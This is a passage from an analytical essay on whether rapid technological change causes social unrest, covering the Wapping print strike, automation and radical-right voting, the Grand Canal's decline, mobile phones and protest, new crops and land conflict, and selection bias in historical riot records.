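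The worst night for the police was 24 January 1987, the anniversary of the strike. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament that 12,500 people had marched and several hundred had attacked the police with rocks, darts and scaffolding poles. According to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, 162 police officers and at least 40 members of the public were injured. Opposition members who had been there accused mounted police of charging peaceful demonstrators.

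Hurd reported 572 injured officers and 1,462 arrests for the whole dispute up to that night. Hansard records 410 injured officers up to 9 January, so about 28% of the police injuries came on the anniversary. The TUC's figure of 1,262 arrests is too low, since Hansard records 1,370 by the end of December. Of the 1,238 people charged by then, 507 were charged with threatening or insulting behaviour, 298 with blocking the highway, and only 84 with assault or bodily harm.

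Many of those arrested at Wapping had not lost a job. Only 15 of the 67 people (22%) arrested on the strike's anniversary were print workers. Textile workers were a similarly small share of those arrested for machine-breaking around Rouen in 1789. Nobody broke the presses at Wapping, although Blissett found evidence that a small group had made serious plans to attack the plant. Technology was a contributing condition of the violence, but the strikers' grievance was the loss of their jobs and of union recognition.

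The strikers twice rejected a settlement. The May 1986 offer included redundancy pay, the right to apply for work at Wapping and the gift of an old printing works. By February 1987 the larger union was almost out of money and faced another seizure of its assets, and both unions gave up. The Christian Science Monitor's *End of Wapping-big press dispute* reported that the dismissed workers had four weeks to apply for compensation and that the unions would get no recognition at the plant. Most other national newspapers soon dropped the unions too and cut thousands of jobs.

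Murdoch's company negotiated similar changes in Australia. The print union there kept its recognition, and workers who left received large payments. Blissett, a former union officer, thinks the London printers could have reached a similar settlement if they had struck in September 1985, before Wapping was ready and while Murdoch was short of cash. He thinks they would still have lost their jobs, but on better terms. Managers he interviewed agreed that the company would have made concessions.

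Longshoremen could still stop the cargo when they bargained in 1960, so employers paid them to accept machines. The printers had already lost the power to stop production when they walked out. This fits the Swedish evidence that workers gain most from a strike when they are hard to replace. It also suggests that technology that quickly replaces strikers could make strikes less effective without making protest more peaceful.

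### Robots and the radical right

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined whether automation affected how people voted in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

To measure each voter's exposure to automation, Anelli and colleagues estimated what work that person would probably have done before robots spread, given their personal characteristics and the jobs that had existed in their region. They combined this with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation and with the pace of robot adoption in the voter's country that year. They did not rely on voters' current jobs because robots may already have changed what work people do. For example, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would appear in the data as a driver.

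People with higher exposure to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjustments for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and the effects of globalisation. The effect on support for the radical left was about a third as strong, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*.

An earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), helps to explain how automation might change votes. People more exposed to automation thought their economic circumstances were worse, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Anelli and colleagues used individual votes and district election results from 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. Because a country's politics might have affected how many robots its firms bought, they used robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable.

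The method assigns high exposure to automation to particular kinds of people in particular regions, without observing whether robots took their jobs. Something else may have pushed those people to the right in the same years. Using data on other countries' robots doesn't fully solve this problem, because an industry that automated across Europe may also have faced new foreign competition across Europe. In an interview with PsyPost, Stanig described automation as one of several processes behind the political change.

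Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election was higher in local labour markets where robots had spread more, after adjusting for trade, offshoring and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won.

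Even a small effect could produce that result, because Trump won the three states by only about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. A shift of well under one percentage point would have changed the outcome, and almost anything that helped Trump slightly could have made that difference. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have been different. Without robots, a car plant in Michigan might have lost its work to a plant abroad, and its workers might have voted for Trump anyway.

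Comparisons between places have another weakness, because automation can change who lives and works there. In *How technological change affects regional voting patterns* (2024), Nikolas Schöll and Thomas Kurer found that German regions which adopted more technology gained enough service and professional jobs to offset their lost factory jobs. The people in the new jobs tended to support progressive mainstream parties. Schöll and Kurer concluded that such regions were unlikely to become populist strongholds. This is consistent with the finding about individuals, since displaced workers can move to the radical right while their region as a whole moves toward progressive mainstream parties. Anelli and colleagues studied individuals partly because winners and losers often live in the same area.

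Election studies may also find little reaction among the workers whom automation has hurt most. In a summary of research, the Institute for the Future of Work reports that the radical right attracts people who fear decline, whereas people already in hardship tend to become apathetic about politics.

Stanig suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why distress over automation has taken a right-wing form. This is plausible, since a worker with no union has fewer ways to protest at work. But showing that voting has replaced striking would require comparing similar workers with and without strong unions, which the voting studies described here did not do.

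### Blaming someone else

People who lose work to a machine do not necessarily blame the machine. The silk weavers of Spitalfields attacked immigrants as well as looms. Using a 2016 survey of Americans, Nicole Wu similarly found in *Misattributed blame?* (2022) that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she adjusted for the usual explanations of these views.

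If such workers are simply mistaken about what threatens them, correcting the mistake should change their politics. Baobao Zhang tested this in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), with three survey experiments on American workers. She told some of them how automation had affected jobs and might affect them in future, then compared their views with those of workers who were not told. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

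Zhang's experiments are good evidence that information alone has little effect, at least in the short run. They are weaker evidence about how people react to automation itself, since reading about job losses for a few minutes is very different from losing a job. They also predate generative AI, so her respondents were mostly thinking about machines that threatened other people's jobs. A politician who spent months telling voters that robots had taken their jobs, as politicians have done with trade and immigration, might have more effect than a paragraph in a survey.

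Anger over automation helps the right, which is puzzling because left-wing parties usually offer more help to people who lose their jobs. Colantone was hopeful about such help. In an interview published by Bocconi University, he argued that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so at least in principle they create the money to compensate the losers. But Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For*, cites earlier research in which welfare payments did not stop displaced workers from turning to populist parties.

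Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, thinks part of the answer is that money can't replace what people get from work. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of the workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. Among workers who valued their job for the purpose, company or status it gave them, belief that the political system is rigged rose most steeply with the expectation that AI would damage their industry.

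The survey can't show whether pessimism about AI leads to distrust of politics or results from it. If only a fifth of workers would refuse the money, compensation could still calm many people, especially if they kept their jobs with a guaranteed wage, as the longshoremen negotiated.

### Votes and riots in the same record

These cases weaken the claim that public order holds during rapid technological change. Electricity led to more strikes in Sweden, containers helped close the Pacific ports for 134 days, and hundreds of people were injured in the Wapping dispute. Counting only attacks on machines would leave out both the Pacific ports and Wapping. Including strikes whose stated purpose was to resist technology would add at most two from Molinder and colleagues' Swedish data.

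Most of the Swedish strikes were demands for higher pay in a growing economy, and some were probably too small to count as social unrest. They contradict the idea that technological change is calm, but they don't show that societies failed to absorb it, because the workers were arguing over how to divide the gains.

Votes should be counted separately from unrest, because elections are one of the main ways a society settles conflict without violence. Adding votes to riots would also make the total meaningless, since a shift of one percentage point in a national election involves far more people than the whole Luddite movement did. It is unclear whether voting reduces unrest by relieving anger or increases it by bringing to power a government that provokes more.

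Someone who counts riots but not votes will underestimate how much automation can disturb politics. If Frey, Berger and Chen are right, robots helped decide the 2016 US presidential election.

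## Can new technology unsettle a society without taking jobs?

Electricity led to more strikes in Swedish parishes even as it created jobs there, so technology can cause unrest without putting large numbers of people out of work. Technology can also unsettle people who never competed with a machine. A new transport route can ruin the towns along the old one. New means of communication can help angry people organise, and a new crop can change what land is worth and who gets to use it.

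### The Grand Canal

For more than 800 years China's Grand Canal carried goods between the south of the country and Beijing. It was 1,776 kilometres long and crossed six provinces that held about 15% of the world's people in 1820. The government maintained it to ship rice collected as tax, and let the grain boats carry other goods duty-free. In 1825 floods breached the canal where it met the Yellow River, and the next year the government tried sending the rice by sea. The trial succeeded, but people with an interest in the canal resisted, and the government reopened it in 1827. Tax rice stopped moving by canal only after 1855, when maintenance also stopped and many sections silted up.

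Cao and Chen (2021), in *Rebel on the Canal*, tested whether the canal's decline led to rebellions. Using 1,144 outbreaks between 1650 and 1911 from the court's official records, they compared the change after 1826 in 73 counties on the canal with the change in other counties of the same provinces. The annual number of rebellions per million people rose by about 0.039 more in the canal counties than in the others. Cao and Chen call this a 117% increase, but that is relative to the average for all counties over the whole period, not the canal counties' own earlier rate.

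The canal's decline had a large effect on canal counties but may have caused only a small part of the region's rise in outbreaks. Across the six provinces, outbreaks rose from 1.35 a year before the change to 10.55 a year after it. The average county had 0.0076 a year. If the 117% increase also applies to the plain number of outbreaks, the canal's decline added about 0.65 a year in the 73 canal counties (0.0076 × 1.17 × 73), or 7% of the total rise. This estimate is probably too low, because Cao and Chen found that the effect spread up to 150 kilometres from the canal, and many of the comparison counties were within that distance.

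The best evidence that the canal mattered is the difference between its northern and southern parts. The whole increase in rebellions came from the north, where the canal became almost unnavigable. The effect was close to zero south of the Yellow River, where the canal needed less upkeep and boats kept using it. Counties along the coast, the Yangtze and the old courier roads showed no similar rise, so being on a major trade route doesn't explain the increase. The timing also fits fairly well. Rebellions in canal counties rose in the first ten years, fell when traffic recovered around 1840, and rose again as the government moved towards closing the canal.

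Starting in 1826 is more debatable, because the canal reopened within a year. Cao and Chen chose that date partly because unrest might have caused the later changes. In the 1850s, for instance, the Taiping rebels held the regions that supplied the rice. As evidence of an early decline, Cao and Chen note that trade at one important customs post fell by about 30% between 1818 and 1831, but some of that fall may have come before the flood.

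New technology had little to do with this. Chinese fleets had sailed as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, so the government was switching to a method it had long been able to use. Reformers argued that sea transport was faster and cheaper and needed less labour, while their opponents warned of disorder. The flood forced officials to decide. The Grand Canal therefore shouldn't be counted as a case of unrest caused by new technology, but it is good evidence of what can happen when any change, technological or not, takes trade away from a region.

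People along the canal did lose their jobs. Historians have linked out-of-work boatmen and dockers to several later rebellions and to the Green Gang, a criminal organisation that grew out of a boatmen's association with more than 50,000 members. Cao and Chen's own evidence that these workers were the ones who rebelled is weak. The effect seems to have been smaller near the Yangtze, where boatmen could find similar work, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

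Innkeepers and shopkeepers in Linqing, a trading city on the northern part of the canal, also lost their customers. The city's population fell from over 200,000 in the late eighteenth century to under 50,000 by the early twentieth. Many people evidently left, but this did not keep the region calm.

### Printing, phones and the internet

A technology can create a grievance by giving people something new to be angry about, or enable protest by making it easier for people who are already angry to act together. The threshing machine created a grievance by taking winter work away from labourers, whereas communications technology mostly enables protest.

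Printing is the oldest example. In 1525 rebellious German peasants set out their demands in the Twelve Articles, and printers produced thousands of copies. The peasants objected to serfdom, tithes and the loss of common woods and meadows, none of which was related to printing.

Statistical evidence also links printing to the Reformation, the movement that split Protestants from the Catholic Church. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Prosperous, literate cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so he used distance from Mainz, where European printing began, as an instrumental variable. His result doesn't measure unrest, because some cities changed their church after riots and others by a council vote.

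Mobile phones allow a more direct test, because researchers can track coverage and protests in the same places. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) did this for the whole of Africa between 1998 and 2012. They found that phones helped people mobilise only during economic downturns, when people had more reason to protest and less to lose by taking part.

Phone companies might have built masts first in towns that were already restless, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrumental variable, since frequent storms damage equipment and slow the spread of coverage. According to the working-paper version of *Liberation Technology*, the estimated effects were, if anything, larger with this method. Journalists may also hear about more protests in places with a phone signal, but the study also used data on whether individuals had taken part in protests, which don't depend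 on news reports.

Phones were a contributing condition, but the grievance came from the downturn. Unrest can also spread without phones, as the Swing riots did by word of mouth.

Mobile internet is harder to classify, because it can reveal wrongs people didn't know about. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of the spread of 3G, the first widely used mobile broadband, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. The drop was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

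This pattern suggests that what people read changed their minds. After corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G instead raised approval of the government. People who first learned of existing corruption on their phones had a new grievance.

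None of this is evidence of unrest, since approval is an opinion and a government can be unpopular for years without people protesting. The study also found that in Europe, the spread of 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for populist parties, but not for the rest of the opposition.

### Potatoes and soy

New crops can make conflict less likely. Europeans began growing potatoes, a South American crop, widely around 1700, and an acre of potatoes fed many more people than an acre of wheat. In *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900* (2019), Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues divided Europe, North Africa and the Near East into squares 400 kilometres across and counted the battles in each over 50-year periods. They tested whether battles became rarer after 1700 in squares where potatoes grow well.

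A square that was one standard deviation better suited to potatoes, a typical difference between squares, had 1.74 fewer battles per period than it otherwise would have had. This effect is surprisingly large, because the average square had only 1.79 battles. A square can't have fewer than zero, so most of the reduction must have come from places where battles were frequent.

The estimate is also less certain than Iyigun and colleagues imply. They call it statistically significant at the 1% level, but their margin of error, roughly 0.3 to 3.2 fewer battles, makes it significant only at the 5% level. The effect was no longer significant when they allowed for how well potatoes grew in neighbouring squares, though it remained significant when they used squares twice as wide.

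The main list in the data includes only conflicts with at least 32 combat deaths, both wars between states and peasant risings. Most of the events in the data were not riots, but a 2017 version of *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900* attributes the decline to fewer civil conflicts, which are closer to social unrest. Iyigun and colleagues suggest that potatoes might reduce conflict because cheaper food can make farmland less worth fighting over and raise real wages, and because even the poorest families could grow potatoes on a small plot.

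Soy had nearly the opposite effect in Brazil. Growing it profitably takes a lot of land and capital, and many small farmers and indigenous communities had no clear title to the land they used. Falcone and Rosenberg (2025), in *Agricultural modernization and redistributive conflict*, found that the expansion of this kind of farming in the mid-1990s led to more land occupations, in which groups move onto private land and claim a right to it. Occupiers had some legal basis, because Brazil's constitution lets the state expropriate unproductive farms.

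*Sow soy and harvest conflict?* (Falcone, Devpolicy, 2020) describes a test of this in Brazil. The test used soil and climate to calculate how much each of more than 5,000 municipalities stood to gain from modern soy farming, then compared land occupations before and after the country opened its farm sector to foreign investors in 1995 and 1996. Where potential yields rose by about 30%, occupations were about 20% more common. Municipalities with more to gain and those with less had followed similar trends before 1995. As soy spread, pasture shrank, and Falcone describes the result as a new kind of enclosure, the process that took common land from English labourers before the Swing riots.

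The study can't separate the effects of the reforms from those of the new farming methods, because the two arrived together. Genetically engineered soy, which tolerates weedkiller and so needs less weeding, went on sale in the United States in 1996, but Brazil did not legalise it until 2003. The reforms therefore probably explain much of a rise in occupations from 1996.

Liang (2018), in *Agriculture, Income and Conflicts*, used the 2003 date instead and found that land conflict fell in the states best suited to the new soy. The two results may be compatible. If conflict in soy regions had already risen in the late 1990s, a comparison starting in 2003 could easily show a fall. Liang also compared whole states, of which Brazil has only 26, so the municipal study is based on far more observations.

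The soy cases also involved lost jobs. In a 2022 version of their study, *Agricultural Modernization and Land Conflict*, Falcone and Rosenberg listed lost farm work and lost access to land among the causes. *The Green Revolution is Not Always Bloodless* (2024) found that Brazilian municipalities with more tractors had more land invasions, and attributed this to tractors replacing farm jobs.

Moreno-Louzada and Menezes Filho (2023), in *Technical Change in Agriculture and Homicides*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They found that murder rates rose after 2003 in places suited to engineered soy, by 0.78 per 100,000 people for each extra tonne per hectare of potential yield. Unemployment did not rise there, because factories hired the displaced farm workers. The researchers therefore concluded that people were probably killing each other over land.

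The numbers don't support that conclusion very well. Their estimate implies about 0.2 extra murders a year in an average municipality with a fairly large gain in potential yield. If a quarter of the roughly 4,200 areas they studied had gains of that size, there would be around 210 extra murders a year. Land conflicts killed about 38 people a year nationwide between 2001 and 2010, according to the church-linked commission that records them. Unless the commission missed most of the deaths, something else must explain most of the extra murders. The effect also disappears in the simplest version of their analysis, which adjusts only for the rural share of the population.

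Land can cause conflict without any new technology. Hellmundt, Cisneros and Kis-Katos (2024), in *Land-use transformation and conflict*, found that pressure to clear land for plantations caused violence during Indonesia's palm oil boom, which came from demand for a familiar crop. The outcome seems to depend on who can use the land afterwards. A poor family could plant potatoes in its garden, whereas soy pushed poor families off land they had been farming. Two crops are too few to establish a rule, but the same distinction could apply to other technologies.

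### What these cases do to a count

The African protests and Brazilian land occupations are both unrest in the sense used here, but a list of attacks on machines would include neither. Counting them makes technological unrest look more common. A count this broad would also include protests over data centres, even when the protesters care about land or electricity rather than their jobs.

The claim that technology caused the unrest is weaker in these cases. When croppers smashed the shearing frames that were replacing them, the link between the machine and the riot was fairly direct. In Africa, phones led to unrest only when there was also a recession, and in Brazil, soy did so only where there were also foreign investors and unclear land titles. Each of these conditions was also a cause, and a government might have prevented the unrest by addressing it without restricting the technology.

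Once nearly everyone owns a phone, people use phones to organise nearly every protest, and the share of unrest that involves technology approaches 100%. But that share doesn't measure whether phones made protest more likely. A better measure is how much phones add to the risk of protest, which on Manacorda and Tesei's evidence is close to zero except in an economic downturn.

Potatoes may have prevented battles, but lists of conflicts include only battles that took place. A count that includes these indirect effects will therefore include the unrest that new technology provoked but miss any it prevented.

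## Which cases get recorded and studied?

Historians rarely write about villages where a threshing machine ran for thirty years without a riot, which makes unrest look more common than it was. But unrest can also look too rare, because many protests left no record and studies can leave out machines that workers or governments stopped before they spread.

### Starting from the riots

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the result the researcher wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this can mislead. Political scientists had noticed that five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) all tightly controlled workers, and many concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries did the same.

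Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions, or workers faced severe violence. She compared these scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. Across the developing world, they accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, because other differences between countries might hide a real effect.

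Specialists on East Asia unintentionally selected fast-growing countries, because countries in the region grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

England's textile districts have a similar place in the history of machine-breaking. Anyone who learns about technology and unrest mainly from Nottingham and Huddersfield is studying a trade and a country that were both unusually prone to riots.

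The choice of dates can also bias a sample. About 14% of the parishes in Caprettini and Voth's study had a riot, but the study covers 1830 to 1832 because that is when the riots took place. In West Sussex, Griffin notes, the attacks came nearly 40 years after a farm at Bignor installed the first threshing mill. A study of most other three-year periods would have found very few attacks on the same kind of machine. Comparing the parishes can still help explain why some had riots and others didn't, but the 14% rate comes from an exceptional period, and a forecaster shouldn't apply it to an ordinary one.

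Adding a few quiet cases helps to test an explanation. The political scientist Theda Skocpol based her theory of revolutions on those in France, Russia and China, but also looked at places such as Prussia in 1848, where the old order survived. Similarly, Yorkshire's acceptance of the scribbling engine helps to explain why West Country scribblers fought it. But a researcher who picks quiet cases by hand also sets their share of the sample, so that share can't be used to estimate how often quiet cases occur.

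How much the bias matters depends on the question. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats the choice of comparison as crucial. A historian doesn't need to study villages that had no riots to learn why the Luddites spared standard frames at Bulwell, but does need to study them to learn how often new machines lead to riots.

### Famous movements

The Luddites gave English a word for people who dislike new technology, and historians have been writing about them for a century. By contrast, Griffin writes that he knows of no systematic study of machine-breaking in Scotland or Wales, and that historians know almost nothing about it in the West Midlands, the centre of the metal trades.

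The incidents Griffin found in these places were small. In 1817 stocking-makers at Jedburgh, in the Scottish Borders, told a man who was working for less than the agreed rate that General Ludd had sent them, and that night someone destroyed his loom. In December 1830 the authorities arrested six young men for wrecking needle-making equipment at Tardebigge in Worcestershire. Griffin expects that more research in neglected places would turn up other incidents like these, but no forgotten revolts. If he is right, historians already know about nearly all the large outbreaks in Britain but are missing many of the small ones.

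Historians may also exaggerate technology's share of unrest if they have studied workers' protests, including those against machines, more closely than other riots. Archer (2000), in *Social unrest and popular protest in England, 1780–1840*, points out that socialist-leaning historians preferred labour struggles and neglected other disturbances, such as riots against the Irish or over ticket prices at Covent Garden Theatre.

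### Riots that left no record

Archer uses the term "dark figure" for disturbances that left no written trace, and considers it the hardest problem with the sources. Threats and grumbling were less likely to be written down than riots, and Griffin thinks the known examples of them are probably a small part of the total. Threats and grumbling don't count as social unrest as defined here, so their absence from the records doesn't lower the count, but it can make people look more content than they were. Nobody knows, for instance, what the Spitalfields weavers said or tried before they burned the looms in 1675.

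Riots went unrecorded too. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* (Griffin, 2009) summarises some of the reasons the historian Roger Wells gave in a 1978 essay on counting eighteenth-century riots. Magistrates might not tell the government about a riot because they would seem to have lost control of their district, and newspaper editors might not report it for fear of encouraging imitators. After the riots of 1830, the County Fire Office told the Home Secretary that it had tried to discourage newspapers from mentioning arson too often. Some places also had no newspaper. Kent had a successful one from 1717, but neighbouring Surrey had no lasting newspaper until 1864.

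Griffin measured how such gaps affected one count. In their standard history of the Swing riots, Hobsbawm and Rudé listed twelve arson attacks in Hampshire, Kent, Surrey and Sussex between Christmas 1830 and the end of 1831. Griffin searched newspapers, Home Office files, letters and court records and found nearly eleven times as many, or about 130. But he found no additional machine-breaking, and two of the cases that Hobsbawm and Rudé had listed never happened.

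Most of the acts missing from the old count were arson, which one person could commit alone, so they may not have been collective. Griffin also found considerably more open protest of other kinds than Hobsbawm and Rudé had, so the old count missed some collective protest too.

The national total grew as well. Hobsbawm and Rudé counted 1,475 incidents, according to *The violent Captain Swing?*. FACHRS's *The Swing Riots Project*, which describes the research behind Caprettini and Voth's riot data, reports more than 3,000 over a wider area. Doubling the number of incidents greatly changes a parish-level estimate but not a count of national outbreaks, which already included 1830.

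A count based on newspapers can also rise when unrest doesn't. England had no provincial newspapers before 1695. Barker puts the number at more than 40 by the mid-eighteenth century, more than 70 by 1800 and 130 in 1832. With three times as many newspapers to search, a historian would probably find more riots in 1832 than in 1750 even if the true number had stayed the same.

Uneven newspaper coverage could create a false link between machines and riots. Newspapers printed both advertisements for threshing machines and reports of riots, so a parish near a newspaper office could easily have more of both on record. Caprettini and Voth adjust for distance from the nearest newspaper town, which reduces this problem.

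Some reports inflate the count because, as Archer notes, nervous magistrates sometimes exaggerated a disturbance to get troops sent. The count also depends on the definition used. The historian John Bohstedt counted a disturbance as a riot only if at least 50 people took part, while Charles Tilly required ten for what he called a contentious gathering. The surviving reports are seldom precise enough to apply either rule. Most Luddite bands had fewer than a dozen members, so Bohstedt's rule would exclude most of the attacks in the most famous machine-breaking movement.

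### Why historians overlooked the hand spinners

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider call the handloom weaver and the coal miner the "tragic heroes" of British economic history. The hand spinner is not among them, although about 700,000 people spun by hand before spinning machines arrived.

Schneider gives three reasons. Historians have underestimated women's work, partly because women often combined several kinds of work for different employers and so left fewer documents than men with a single trade. Some scholars have claimed that women chose to give up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. Finally, no national unemployment statistics exist for the period, and economic historians had not considered using descriptive sources systematically, so they never tried to measure the loss.

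The most contentious of these claims is that women left by choice. Humphries and Schneider argue that the size and timing of the job losses suggest many women had no work to choose. They add that the loss was hidden within families, because a woman who lost her spinning work came to depend on her husband's wages and was never recorded as unemployed.

Plenty of evidence survived for researchers to study. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* draws on more than 2,200 observations. Some people also noticed the problem at the time. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they were replacing workers, and Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

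Leaving the spinners out of a list of large displacements makes technological change look less harmful than it was. It also overstates how often displacement leads to revolt, because the spinners mostly stayed quiet. Adding more women's work to the history of technology may therefore reveal a lot of hardship but few riots.

Some protests by women may be missing from the records. Griffin describes English machine-breaking as almost entirely male, whereas women usually led it in the Ottoman Empire. English women may have attacked fewer machines, or they may seldom appear in court records because the authorities were less likely to arrest and prosecute them.

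The record for colonised peoples is thinner still. Lancashire's mills took work from hand spinners in India as well as in Norfolk, but colonial officials wrote many of the surviving documents and had little reason to record villagers' complaints about mill-made yarn. Six of the nine machine-breaking episodes compared earlier took place in England and none in a colony, which could easily reflect where historians have looked.

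### Machines that never spread

Suppose inventors introduce twenty new machines, workers riot over five of them, and governments respond by banning three of those five. A historian who later studies only the seventeen machines that spread will find riots over two, or 12%, when the true figure was 25%.

Some real bans did follow riots, as at Troyes in 1789. In the early seventeenth century, ribbon weavers in Leiden rioted against the engine loom, which wove several ribbons at once, and the authorities banned it. London weavers burned engine looms in 1675, but no ban followed.

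Other bans are harder to interpret. France prohibited cotton printing from 1686 to 1759, and some historians have seen this as lasting protection for its older textile industries. Crosby's doctoral thesis (2015) challenges that view, so the ban is doubtful evidence that anyone was trying to protect workers or avoid disorder. If a machine was banned before anyone lost work, nobody knows whether workers would have rioted, so it shouldn't be counted as a case either with or without unrest.

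The tale of Elizabeth I refusing William Lee a patent for his stocking frame is much weaker evidence. In Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019), the economist Timothy Taylor tried to trace the queen's supposed words. A World Bank report quotes them and cites a county history, but Taylor couldn't find them there. *Why Nations Fail* cites a village website written as if by Lee. The source seems to be an 1831 history by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate industry. Henson got most of his information from elderly stocking-makers born about a century after the supposed conversation.

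Even in Henson's version, the queen refused Lee money and a monopoly but did not ban the machine. She said she might have granted a patent for a machine that made silk stockings. Henson adds that Parliament already resented royal monopolies. Whatever the queen said, the frame was an established method of production by the 1620s, so it doesn't belong on a list of blocked technologies.

Historians may also neglect the places where workers held off machines, because they know that mechanisation prevailed in the end. Hobsbawm complained in 1952 that most students of the subject thought mechanisation was bound to triumph and resistance to it was pointless. Historians who hold that view have little reason to ask how many machines riots delayed or kept out.

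### Countries that grew rich

The brief histories that Schneider and Vipond criticise are mostly about Britain, which grew rich without a revolution. People who generalise from them are therefore generalising from a transition that ended well. If unrest had stopped industrialisation in another country, economists would be less likely to use that country as their example.

Even a dataset of all existing countries can be biased if the thing under study affected which countries survived, as Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. Suppose that cheap factory goods caused turmoil in several small states and that industrial powers then conquered those states. A modern list of countries would leave them out, and the survivors would look calmer than the original group.

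Relying on British history may make the outcome of rapid change look too good, but it probably also makes machine riots look too common, because Britain had unusually many of them.

### Which way the errors run

No single correction works for these effects, because they distort different lists in opposite directions. A history of machine-breaking includes most of the large riots but few of the quiet transitions, so its readers will overestimate how common unrest was. A list of inventions that changed the world leaves out the machines that crowds or governments stopped, and seldom mentions riots over the machines it includes, so its readers will underestimate unrest.

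The likely direction of the bias also depends on the size of the unrest. Troops, trials and executions generate a lot of paperwork, so historians probably know of nearly every British rising since 1700 that lasted for weeks. Machines introduced without unrest leave few records. A complete record would therefore add many more of these quiet cases than large risings, which would lower the estimated frequency of large-scale unrest. Small incidents, such as a dozen men smashing a loom at night, are also poorly recorded, so it is unknown whether a complete record would raise or lower their estimated frequency.

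### Fairer samples

Geddes recommends defining all the cases a claim should apply to and, if there are too many to study, choosing among them at random. In a study of technological unrest, the choice mustn't depend on whether anyone rioted.

One way is to sample by technology. A researcher could draw machines at random from patent applications and from inventors' requests to guilds and town councils, then follow each for the same number of years whether or not it spread. Using only granted patents would leave out many blocked machines and unpatented ones like Lee's.

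Schneider and his colleague Jonathan Jayes are looking for other technologies that replaced jobs and have found several notable examples. They are choosing cases by job losses, so their list should include some that caused little or no unrest.

Sampling by occupation is becoming easier. Liu et al. (2025), who say systematic evidence on technology and the long-run demand for labour is limited, have built a measure of each occupation's exposure to new technology. According to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, they used language models to describe the tasks in every US census occupation and used patent documents to estimate each one's exposure between 1850 and 2020. A researcher could choose 50 highly exposed occupations at random and search for strikes and riots in each. However, a census of occupations tends to miss people like the hand spinners, because few of them had a formal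 occupation.

Sampling by place would catch more of these cases. A researcher would choose towns or parishes at random and read whatever records survive from each over several decades, not just from the years with riots. This would be slow, and the sample would need to account for which places had a newspaper. But it is the only one of these methods likely to pick up indirect losses, such as those of innkeepers and shopkeepers in Linqing when boats stopped using the Grand Canal.

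## What frequency does the record support?

Nobody has yet drawn a fair sample of this kind, so any estimate has to rest on the cases historians happen to have studied. The best place to start is the dataset of English and Welsh parishes in 1830, because it includes the parishes that had no unrest.

### Two answers from the same parishes

Caprettini and Voth found a threshing machine on record in about 5.3% of their 9,674 parishes, or roughly 513. Applying their riot rates (26.1% with a recorded machine, 13.6% without) gives these numbers:

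| | Rioted | Did not riot | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded machine | 134 | 379 | 513 |
| No recorded machine | 1,246 | 7,915 | 9,161 |
| All parishes | 1,380 | 8,294 | 9,674 |

The share of parishes with a machine that rioted is very different from the share of rioting parishes that had a machine:

P(riot | machine) = 134 ÷ 513 ≈ 26%

P(machine | riot) = 134 ÷ 1,380 ≈ 10%

Parishes with a recorded machine were nearly twice as likely to have a riot, yet 90% of the parishes that rioted had no machine on record. Both are true because so few parishes had a recorded machine. Quoting only the 90% could make the machines seem harmless.

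The added risk gives a third answer. If the machines caused the whole difference of 12.5 percentage points, they would account for about 64 of the 513 parishes with machines having a riot (513 × 0.125), which is less than 5% of all the parishes that rioted. So a cause can double the risk of a riot wherever it is present and still explain very few of all riots.

Unrecorded machines change these figures a good deal. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, so at least 23% of the rioting parishes must have had one. Nobody can correct the 26% in the same way, because parishes without riots had no attacks to reveal unrecorded machines.

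A forecaster who knows that a new technology is coming needs the chance of unrest given the technology.

### Parishes, counties, decades and trades

The 26% is the chance for one parish over three exceptional years. Larger units give higher rates because a single riot is enough to count the whole unit as violent. In a county of 300 parishes, each with an independent 1% chance of a riot, the chance of at least one riot would be 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real riots cluster because they spread from parish to parish, so the true figure would be lower, but the rate would still rise steeply with the size of the unit.

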